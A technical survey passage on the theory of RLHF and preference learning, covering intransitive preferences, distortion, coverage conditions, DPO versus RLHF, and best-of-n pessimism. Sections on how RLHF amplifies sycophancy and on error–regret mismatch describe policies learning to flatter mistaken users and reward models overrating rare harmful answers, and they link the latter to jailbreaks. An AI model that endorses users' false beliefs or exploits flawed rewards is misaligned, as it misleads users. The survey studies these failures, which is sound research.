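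A better policy can make the problem worse because it fills the list annotators choose from with similar good answers. Xu and colleagues prove this for a population with two types of people, each preferring a different type of message. If the policy writes the more popular type 80% of the time and annotators choose from four messages, the learned reward is higher for the less popular type whenever fewer than 66% of people prefer the more popular one.

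Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, but warn that this might have its own flaws. In their example, recording that the chosen answer beat each of the others does not help. GPT-3.5 gets three wins in each of the 30% of queries where it is chosen and one loss in each of the rest, so it again wins 56% of the comparisons between the two models. Full rankings, which InstructGPT's labellers gave, avoid the error. An annotator who wants detail would rank GPT-3.5 below all three GPT-4 answers, so splitting each ranking into every pair yields the correct 30%.

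### Tests on people and on language models

Psychologists have studied intransitive choices at least since Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, but there is little direct evidence about people comparing chatbot responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Preference datasets are a poor substitute because a single person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, and detecting one in a group requires several people to judge the same three responses. Even with 100 labels per pair, the true 74.9% and the predicted 87.6% in the two-group example would differ by only a little over two standard errors. MultiPref has four labels per pair, although a test could pool many prompts.

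Human data do show mixed groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to answers from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. The largest component, 59% of the mixture, represents a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represents a preference for protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern. Additive log-odds fail for this kind of population, though the survey questions are very different from ordinary chat and disagreement alone does not imply a preference cycle.

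A theoretical argument suggests that preference cycles should be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe the probability as growing with the number of annotators. But with three responses and uniformly random rankings, adding annotators raises it only to about 9%. Annotators who share standards of quality should produce fewer cycles than random rankings do.

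Language models are easier to test than people because a researcher can repeat a question thousands of times. The results matter for RLHF when a model serves as the judge. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates do not refute Bradley–Terry, because noise alone can produce cycles. If three answers are equally good and the judge picks between each pair at random, a quarter of such triples will be cyclic on average.

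Chawla and colleagues tried to rule out noise as the explanation for intransitive choices. They asked seven open-weight models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, to compare all pairs among 50 jokes, 50 people from the Moral Machine, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts. They measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then compared this with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single ordering, without assuming a logistic link. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, even with the prompt and presentation order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete.

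With prompt and order fixed, the effect (the typical excess shortfall per triple) ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The simulation approximates each item's position by its average win rate, so it does not strictly exclude every possible single ordering.

Mixtures of orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But they do not explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B violated transitivity on the Moral Machine in every condition, yet its fitted mixture had only one component. On factual questions, Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra components to confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two components and forty-first in the largest component.

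### Average utility and majority winners

If no single reward describes everyone, RLHF has to compromise, and how well it does so depends on the goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge it by the average benefit to users, while Xiao and colleagues judge it by whether the majority's choice comes first.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows Bradley–Terry with reward $\kappa$ times that utility. The number $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose. At $\kappa = 5$, someone comparing the best conceivable response with the worst picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst possible population. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at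 least

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5 for $\kappa = 10$.

The proof uses a small minority that loves response $a$ and a large majority that slightly prefers every other response. Gölz and colleagues balance the groups so that every win rate is exactly 50%. Strong preferences affect a win rate less than proportionally because the logistic curve flattens. Response $a$ therefore has $D(\kappa)$ times the average utility of the others, but no number of comparisons can identify it.

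Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most $D(\kappa)^2$ and grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. The construction behind this result is an extreme case with three responses, in which the comparisons almost always include $c$, but the reference policy almost never writes it. The KL limit therefore leaves the policy to choose between $a$ and $b$, whose rewards depend on rare wins against $c$. At $\kappa = 10$, if one person in 5,000 loves $b$, RLHF can choose $b$ over $a$ even though the average utility of $a$ is 500 times that of $b$. This requires $c$ to make up more than 99.99% of the responses drawn for comparison. Developers usually compare responses from a policy close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can grow exponentially when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

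Xiao and colleagues start from a different description of the data. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, which they consider realistic because extra labels cost money. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate is simply the share of its rivals that it beat. A response that beat all its rivals has the highest score, so the Borda order puts it first. (Strictly, no finite estimate exists in this case, because the likelihood keeps improving as the winner's reward grows.)

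| | Gölz and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people choose | Each follows Bradley–Terry with their own utilities | In any way, including cycles |
| Labels | Unlimited comparisons from a varied population | One label for every pair of responses |
| Reward class | Any value for each response | Any value for each response |
| Standard of success | Average utility in the worst population | First place for a response that wins all its pairings |
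| Result for RLHF | Utility can fall far below the best attainable | RLHF meets the standard |

In the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, one person labels each pair, so the majority preference for that pair is one person's choice. If the population's favourite response beats each rival 60% of the time and the labels are independent, it wins all its pairings with probability 22% when there are four responses and 1.7% when there are nine. The response that RLHF ranks first may therefore not be the one most people prefer. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from many prompts at once. A reward model that treats similar prompts alike averages their labels, which restores the population's win rates and the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental".

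For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair and then fitting the reward to the results. This method, known in voting theory as Copeland's rule, puts blue first in the colour example. It discards the margin of each vote, so 51 to 49 counts as much as 100 to 0.

Both results can hold in the same case. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B with a reward gap of 3, and 40% prefer B to A with a gap of 10. A wins 57% of comparisons, so RLHF favours the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues want. But B's average reward is 2.2 higher, which is the kind of loss Gölz and colleagues measure. Showing that RLHF selects majority winners therefore does not answer their objection. However, their bounds do not show how large the loss is for a real population, because nobody has measured its utilities.

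### Preferences without a single reward

A developer can drop the scalar reward and directly learn the probability that one response beats another. A model that takes both responses as input can represent cycles, but comparing every pair among $K$ responses takes about $K^2/2$ evaluations. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to $K$ by giving each response a vector $v$ instead of one number. The log-odds of response $i$ over response $j$ are $\langle R v_i, v_j \rangle$, where $R$ rotates pairs of coordinates by 90 degrees. With two coordinates, one of them constant, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

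On a dataset built to contain cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. It also outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, which is not designed to test cycles, so its flexibility may have benefits beyond modeling them.

Without a reward, policy training needs a new objective. One option is to maximize the win rate against a fixed opponent, which resembles NVIDIA's comparison of every response with one fixed answer. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed, instead looks for a policy that performs best against its strongest opponent:

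$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

On average, the solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the colour example, it always answers blue. In a symmetric cycle of three responses, it gives each one a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion never exceeds $D(\kappa)$, whichever pairs the developer compares and whatever the reference policy and KL limit. The Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility, and a policy with much lower average utility could not do so. The guarantee assumes that the developer solves the game exactly. Nash learning also does not recover how strongly people feel, so in the case of the 60% and the 40% it chooses A, as RLHF does.

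### A good fit to biased labels

Labellers can satisfy every assumption of Bradley–Terry and still teach the wrong reward. Suppose a labeller values correctness at 1 and agreement with the user at 1.5, and chooses by the logistic formula. A response that endorses the user's false belief then beats a correction 62% of the time. The model fits these choices perfectly, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of endorsing the false belief by about 148. The standard guarantee still holds, but its "true reward" is the labeller's.

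Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when RLHF makes a policy more sycophantic. For a prompt that implies a false belief, they take the log-odds that labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average equals the mean learned reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. When it is positive, weak optimization makes the policy more sycophantic. The effect of strong optimization depends on the highest-scoring responses and can go in the opposite direction. A policy that almost never agrees with the false belief before optimization changes little.

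A bias toward agreement can persist in the learned reward even when the Bradley–Terry model is moderately wrong. If the fitted win probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias above 0.56 in log-odds (choosing agreement more than about 64% of the time) still produces a positive reward gap.

To see how often rewards favor agreeing with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic as $n$ grew; on the others, it made them less sycophantic. The researchers had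 measured the reward preference on a different model's responses, so it predicted the effect of sampling on responses that weren't used to measure it.

The experiment shows that biased rewards change behaviour in the predicted direction but does not establish that labellers caused the bias. The researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and the two sets of responses may also have differed in tone or fluency. On most prompts the reward models favoured the correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

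They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops optimization from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and the comparisons provide neither.

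## Coverage that is assumed known

Even if labellers want exactly what the developer wants and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their choices give information only about the responses they compared, while training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. Theorists use a *coverage* condition to specify how widely the data must range. They usually assume that the condition holds with some constant, which appears in the bound but which no developer of a language model can compute.

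### Three conditions on coverage

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability with which the source of the compared responses produces $y$. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

Theorems differ in which policies must have a small coefficient. *Single-policy coverage* concerns only $\pi^\star$, the optimal policy under the true reward. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it this way, with the reference policy as $\mu$. *Global coverage* requires one constant for every policy, including a policy that always gives the rarest response, so the constant is 1 divided by the smallest probability in $\mu$. *KL-ball coverage*, which *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses, lies between these two and requires a constant only for policies within a given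 KL divergence of the reference policy.

A small example shows how the three differ. The reference policy, which also generates the data, gives response $y_1$ with probability 50%, $y_2$ with 49.9% and $y_3$ with 0.1%. The true reward is 1 for $y_3$ and 0 for the others, and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Condition | Policy that needs the most coverage | Its probability of $y_3$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
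| Single-policy | $\pi^\star$ | 12.9% | 129 |
| KL ball of 1 nat | The policy in the ball that favours $y_3$ most | 22.1% | 221 |
| Global | The policy that always gives $y_3$ | 100% | 1,000 |

Suppose that the reward model wrongly gives $y_3$ a reward of 0. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.032 on responses from the reference policy, because $y_3$ hardly ever appears. The error is 0.36 on responses from $\pi^\star$, and 1 for a policy that always gives $y_3$. In general, the error under a policy $\pi$ can be up to $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ times the error under the reference policy, and both policies in this example reach that bound.

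The global constant is too large to be useful for a language model, because the least likely of the $10^{500}$ possible 100-token responses counted earlier has a probability of at most $10^{-500}$.

### Coverage in feature space

Linear rewards allow a milder condition, which bounds the factor $\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}}$ from the standard guarantee. In the example, about 200 of 100,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy compare $y_3$ with another response. If each response has its own feature and $y_1$ is the baseline, the factor is 22.4 for always giving $y_3$ and 1.4 for always giving $y_2$, so the error bound is 16 times as large for the rare response.

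When responses share features, the factor can be finite even though the ratio $\pi/\mu$ is infinite. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the data contain only the first two. The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, so comparisons of the first two also determine the reward of the third.

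In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both reinforcement learning and DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though none of the 10,000 comparisons included it. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data regardless of their quality.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define a similar coefficient as the smallest $C$ for which the feature covariance of the target policy is at most $C$ times that of the sampling policy. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio. They also prove that the dependence on coverage is real. For any method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the starting policy, the worst-case KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order $C/n$ once $n$ is large.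 A better algorithm for the same data cannot remove the constant. (New comparisons during training can improve coverage, which is a matter for the single-round premise.)

### A greedy policy that stays bad

Zhu and colleagues show what can happen when a developer maximizes the MLE reward and ignores coverage. Their example has one prompt, four responses, and true weights of $(-1, 0.1, 0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
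|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | −0.9 | $n - 1$ with $a_2$ |
| $a_2$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | −1 | $n - 1$ with $a_1$, one with $a_3$ |
| $a_3$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | One with $a_2$ |
| $a_4$ | $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0.1 | None |

The comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ depend only on the second weight, so the only data on the first weight is a single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The worse response, $a_2$, wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, and the MLE makes that weight as large as the limit on the length of $\theta$ allows. With a limit of $B = 2$ and large $n$, the estimate is about 1.36, although the true weight is −1. The greedy policy then picks $a_1$, with an estimated reward of 1.46, over $a_4$, with an estimated reward of 0.1, and loses 1.0 in true reward.

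The average loss is therefore at least about 0.27 for large $n$, and Zhu and colleagues prove a loss of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The construction has only one informative comparison, however large the dataset is. If a fixed share of the pairs compared $a_2$ with $a_3$, the first weight would eventually become accurate and the failure would end. For a language model, though, some kinds of response will always have appeared in the data only once or not at all.

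### Pessimism and what it needs

Pessimism repairs the example by subtracting from each policy's estimated value the largest error that the data allow. Zhu and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes

$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $f$ is the bound on the error of the weights from the standard guarantee. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true weights lie in the confidence set, and then no policy's score exceeds its true value relative to the baseline. The score of the best policy falls short of its true value by at most $2f$ times its own coverage factor. The policy with the highest score must be at least that good.

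With $a_3$ as the baseline in the example, the coverage factor of $a_4$ is close to 1, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ exactly as $a_1$ differs from $a_2$. The factor of $a_1$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. Since $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the penalty on $a_4$ vanishes as data accumulate, while the penalty on $a_1$ stays constant and large enough to rule it out.

The features and weights here give $\gamma \approx 1/288$, so if the constant in the bound is 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, $f$ falls below 0.1 only after about 50 million comparisons. Until then the pessimistic policy would usually choose $a_3$, whose reward is known without estimation. In this case it would lose just 0.1, because the safe response is nearly as good as the best one.

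A developer can run the procedure without knowing how well the data cover the best policy, though poor coverage weakens the guarantee. The developer does need the features, the data covariance, the distribution of prompts and the radius $f$, which depends on a bound on the length of the true weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline. They also warn that developers may not be able to implement the algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network. Fine-tuning changes the features, so an $f$ computed from the last layer can be too small. Developers can instead estimate uncertainty from an ensemble of reward models.

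Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, but it and the covariance penalty can penalize different responses. If the compared responses in this example came from the reference policy, that policy produces almost only $a_1$ and $a_2$. A moderately strong KL penalty would then keep the trained policy on those two poor responses and away from $a_4$. The KL penalty depends only on how rare a response is under the reference policy, while the covariance penalty measures whether the data determine the response's reward.

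### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage and that RLHF needs only KL-ball coverage. They call RLHF online because the policy generates new responses during training, but RLHF requires no new human labels, unlike the online DPO described earlier.

A variant of the first example shows why DPO fails. In it, the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so a policy can move any amount of probability to $y_3$ without changing the loss, as long as it reduces the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same proportion.

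Song and colleagues strengthen the result by requiring the implied rewards themselves to be accurate, not just the gap between them. Even so, if both implied rewards are too low by 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy produces $y_3$ 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its objective value is minus infinity.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL penalty is finite. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-50}$, its term in the penalty would subtract about 1.1 units of reward. The labels would still provide no protection if $y_3$ were a terrible answer.

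RLHF and DPO behave differently here because they evaluate the KL penalty on different responses. RLHF averages it over responses sampled from the trained policy, so it penalizes a policy that starts to write $y_3$. DPO evaluates the probability ratios only on responses in the dataset, where $y_3$ never occurs.

If all learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the exact maximizer of the RLHF objective satisfies

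$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{2R'/\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The RLHF policy therefore lies in a KL ball of known size. Song and colleagues conclude that its loss is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{KL}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the coverage coefficient for that ball and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses. The bound for DPO is the same, except that the global coverage coefficient replaces $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Song and colleagues assume bounded rewards for RLHF but not for DPO, because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores but have no equally natural limit for DPO's implied rewards. Without that assumption, RLHF could fail on the same example as DPO.

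The separation is between a finite guarantee and no guarantee, but the finite one can still be very weak. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the ratio of policy probability to reference probability is about 490 million. A small KL divergence does not ensure a small ratio either. A policy only 1 nat from the reference can give a 1% probability to a response whose reference probability is $10^{-46}$.

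For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF. The conjecture is less convincing for the exact maximizer, because the bound on the maximizer's ratio holds for every reward the model might have learned. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that acting greedily on the estimated reward is efficient both offline and online when the objective includes a KL penalty. This is compatible with the four-response counterexample, because the counterexample measures a policy by reward alone.

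### HyPO

Based on this analysis, Song and colleagues propose a repair for DPO called *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no labels or reward model. The table gives Song and colleagues' results for summaries of Reddit posts with two small Pythia models, averaged over three runs.

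| Parameters | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fall in KL divergence is clear, but the smaller model's gain in win rate is less certain because each win rate has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs. On Llama 3 8B, HyPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. It also avoided DPO's decline on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, where the original model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09.

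HyPO still had a lower win rate on the summaries than full reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not fully explain the advantage of online methods, and suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

### Coverage and best-of-n

Best-of-$N$ sampling has a coverage coefficient of at most $N$, because a response has $N$ chances to be drawn and so is returned with at most $N$ times its reference probability. If the reward model has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on reference responses, its root-mean-square error on the returned responses is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. Increasing $N$ makes a good response more likely to appear among the samples, but it also makes the reward model more likely to overrate a bad one.

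Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a bound. They measure coverage by an average instead of a maximum,

$$\bar C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi^\star$ can be any good policy that serves as the standard of comparison. In the first example this average is 17.5, although the maximum is 129. For rewards between 0 and $R$, and up to constants, the loss of best-of-n is at most

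$$R\,\frac{\bar C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $R = 1$, $\bar C = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and constants ignored, the bound is lowest near $N = 440$, at 0.31. By $N = 10{,}000$ it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the decline is not just a weakness of the proof.

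No method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14 \sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon$, however much compute it uses. Best-of-n can come close to this limit if the maximum ratio is also small and the developer chooses $N$ well. In general, its loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

The proposed method, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the limit up to a constant. It also samples $N$ responses, but accepts each with probability proportional to how far its learned reward exceeds a threshold. A KL penalty would make that probability rise exponentially. The linear rule is the exact solution of an objective that penalizes the $\chi^2$ divergence. This divergence equals $\tfrac12(\bar C(\pi) - 1)$, so the objective penalizes poor coverage directly.

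For a fixed penalty strength, the guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the pessimistic method kept its gains. But the best penalty strength depends on $\bar C$ and $\varepsilon$, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both may be unknown.

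### What developers measure instead

Single-policy coverage depends on $\pi^\star$, which depends on the true reward that the developer is trying to learn. Global and KL-ball coverage involve a maximum over more responses than anyone could enumerate. The covariance factor requires fixed features and the average features of the best policy's responses.

$\mu$ is also often unknown. Public preference datasets contain responses from many models, and a developer may not have the probabilities those models assigned to them. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) treats the source of the data as separate from the reference policy, so it must assume that the data also cover the reference policy's actions in the states $\pi^\star$ reaches. Kim and colleagues likewise note that if another model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is that model's.

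Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, agree that data rarely meet the usual coverage conditions in high dimensions. They make the weaker assumption that the part of any feature vector outside the directions already in the data shrinks as the dataset grows. Their bound then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. But they assume that training has access to the true reward, so the bound does not account for errors in a learned one. They also assume that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which permits at most $d$ responses per prompt, where $d$ is the feature dimension.

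Developers use three substitutes. The first is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which they can estimate by sampling from the trained policy and averaging the log-probability ratio. The same samples could in principle estimate $\bar C(\pi)$ for the trained policy by averaging the ratio itself, but a few rare responses can dominate that average. If the trained policy gives a response 1% of the time that the reference policy almost never gives, 50 samples will miss it with probability 61%.

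Another substitute is the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. Those pairs normally come from the same source as the training data, so this accuracy is an average over $\mu$ and, like the training loss, is insensitive to errors where $\mu$ puts little probability.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can also count how often the reference policy succeeds. This comes closest to measuring coverage, but it isn't possible for open-ended conversation, which has no such check. If a fraction $s$ of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are correct, the policy that gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions, has a coverage coefficient of exactly $1/s$. A success rate of 5% gives a coefficient of 20. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the coefficient is probably above 33.

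*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring training for changes in the distribution of scores, rejection rates, disagreement between verifiers, and responses with very high rewards but little independent support. It also recommends testing the policy on measures other than the reward model used in training. These checks can show that a policy has left the covered region, but only after it has done so.

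### Reward models on unfamiliar responses

How much worse a reward model performs on unfamiliar responses depends on how it computes the reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models, which have a linear head, and implicit ones, the kind that DPO fits, on the UltraFeedback dataset. Both kinds started from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on held-out pairs, on paraphrased or translated versions of those pairs, and on mathematics and code.

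The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on ordinary pairs and performed worse under paraphrase and translation. On mathematics and code, they did as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit models' dependence on specific tokens. Training an implicit model to raise the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase consists of different tokens. An explicit model represents a response and its paraphrase by similar hidden states, so a comparison that covers one largely covers the other.

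The experiment counts how often each kind of model was more accurate, so it shows which kind did better under each change but not how much accuracy either lost. It also uses fixed test sets, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

### Low average error and a bad policy

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still produce a bad policy. Lukas, Leon Lang and four co-authors call this *error–regret mismatch* in a summary of their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ on it leads to an optimal policy with a regret below $L$. (Error here is a fraction of the reward's range, and regret a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.)

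Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe for a small enough $\epsilon$. But the guarantee requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $L$ times the probability of the rarest response, and this requirement is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With the language-model figures above, the average error would have to be below $10^{-500}$.

For a realistic error tolerance $\epsilon$, a data distribution is unsafe if the responses of even one bad policy make up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, because the reward model can overrate those responses with hardly any increase in its average error. Lukas and co-authors imagine a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests but has almost never seen a harmful answer with cat emojis in place of the spaces. Adding such answers to the data does not solve the problem if there are many other harmful styles. With 100 distinct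 styles, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, so every possible dataset is unsafe when $\epsilon$ is slightly above 1%.

The result extends to RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy produces rarely enough. This seems to conflict with the protection that Song and colleagues prove, but the size of the reward error explains the difference. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\beta = 0.1$, and a response with reward 0 has a reference probability of $10^{-50}$. For the KL-penalized policy to produce this response half of the time, its learned reward would have to be about 12.5, yet the average error would still be only about $10^{-49}$. If the developer clips learned rewards to between 0 and 1, the penalty lets the policy multiply the response's probability by at most 22,000, which leaves it negligible.

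Clipping protects less well against bad responses that are individually rare but collectively common. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores those answers 1 and everything else 0.5, the trained policy writes them 1.5% of the time.

Lukas and co-authors offer their result as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. They stress that their analysis is worst-case and that deep learning often does better. The theorem shows that a harmful reward model can have low average error, but not how often training produces one.

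## Exact optimization of the reward model and the policy

The optimizer also affects whether training produces a harmful reward model, and the theorems assume exact optimization of both the reward model and the policy. In practice, developers stop training the reward model early because the exact minimum of the loss is often a bad estimate. The optimal policy has a one-line formula, but gradient training does not reach that policy.

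### One label and an infinite reward gap

Suppose a labeller compares two responses once. If $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. This loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\Delta$ is infinite, even if the labeller would choose the losing response 40% of the time.

The same thing happens with a whole dataset if some reward in the class ranks every pair the way it was labelled, because scaling that reward up always lowers the loss. Statisticians call such data *separable*. With a linear reward, the data are separable for any labels if the feature differences $z_i$ are linearly independent, which is possible for up to $d$ pairs. A network with billions of trainable weights can usually fit many more pairs.

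The standard guarantee prevents infinite reward gaps only by limiting the length of the weight vector to $B$, so on separable data the theorist's choice of $B$ determines how large the learned gaps are.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the infinite reward gap makes the optimal policy give the losing response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous, because the few labels collected for a pair may all agree. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent labels agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

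Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers underfit the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks that protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the point and warns that DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

Their remedy, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. For a pair with one label, IPO's squared loss is lowest when the policy multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, or about 148 for $\beta = 0.1$. This target is the same for every such pair, so IPO limits the damage from a wrong label but still gives that label as much weight as a right one.

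### Stopping after one pass

Gradient training never reaches an infinite gap. For a single pair and a step size of 1, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, to 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. The scale of the reward therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Since the optimal policy depends only on $r/\beta$, training the reward model longer acts like weakening the KL penalty.

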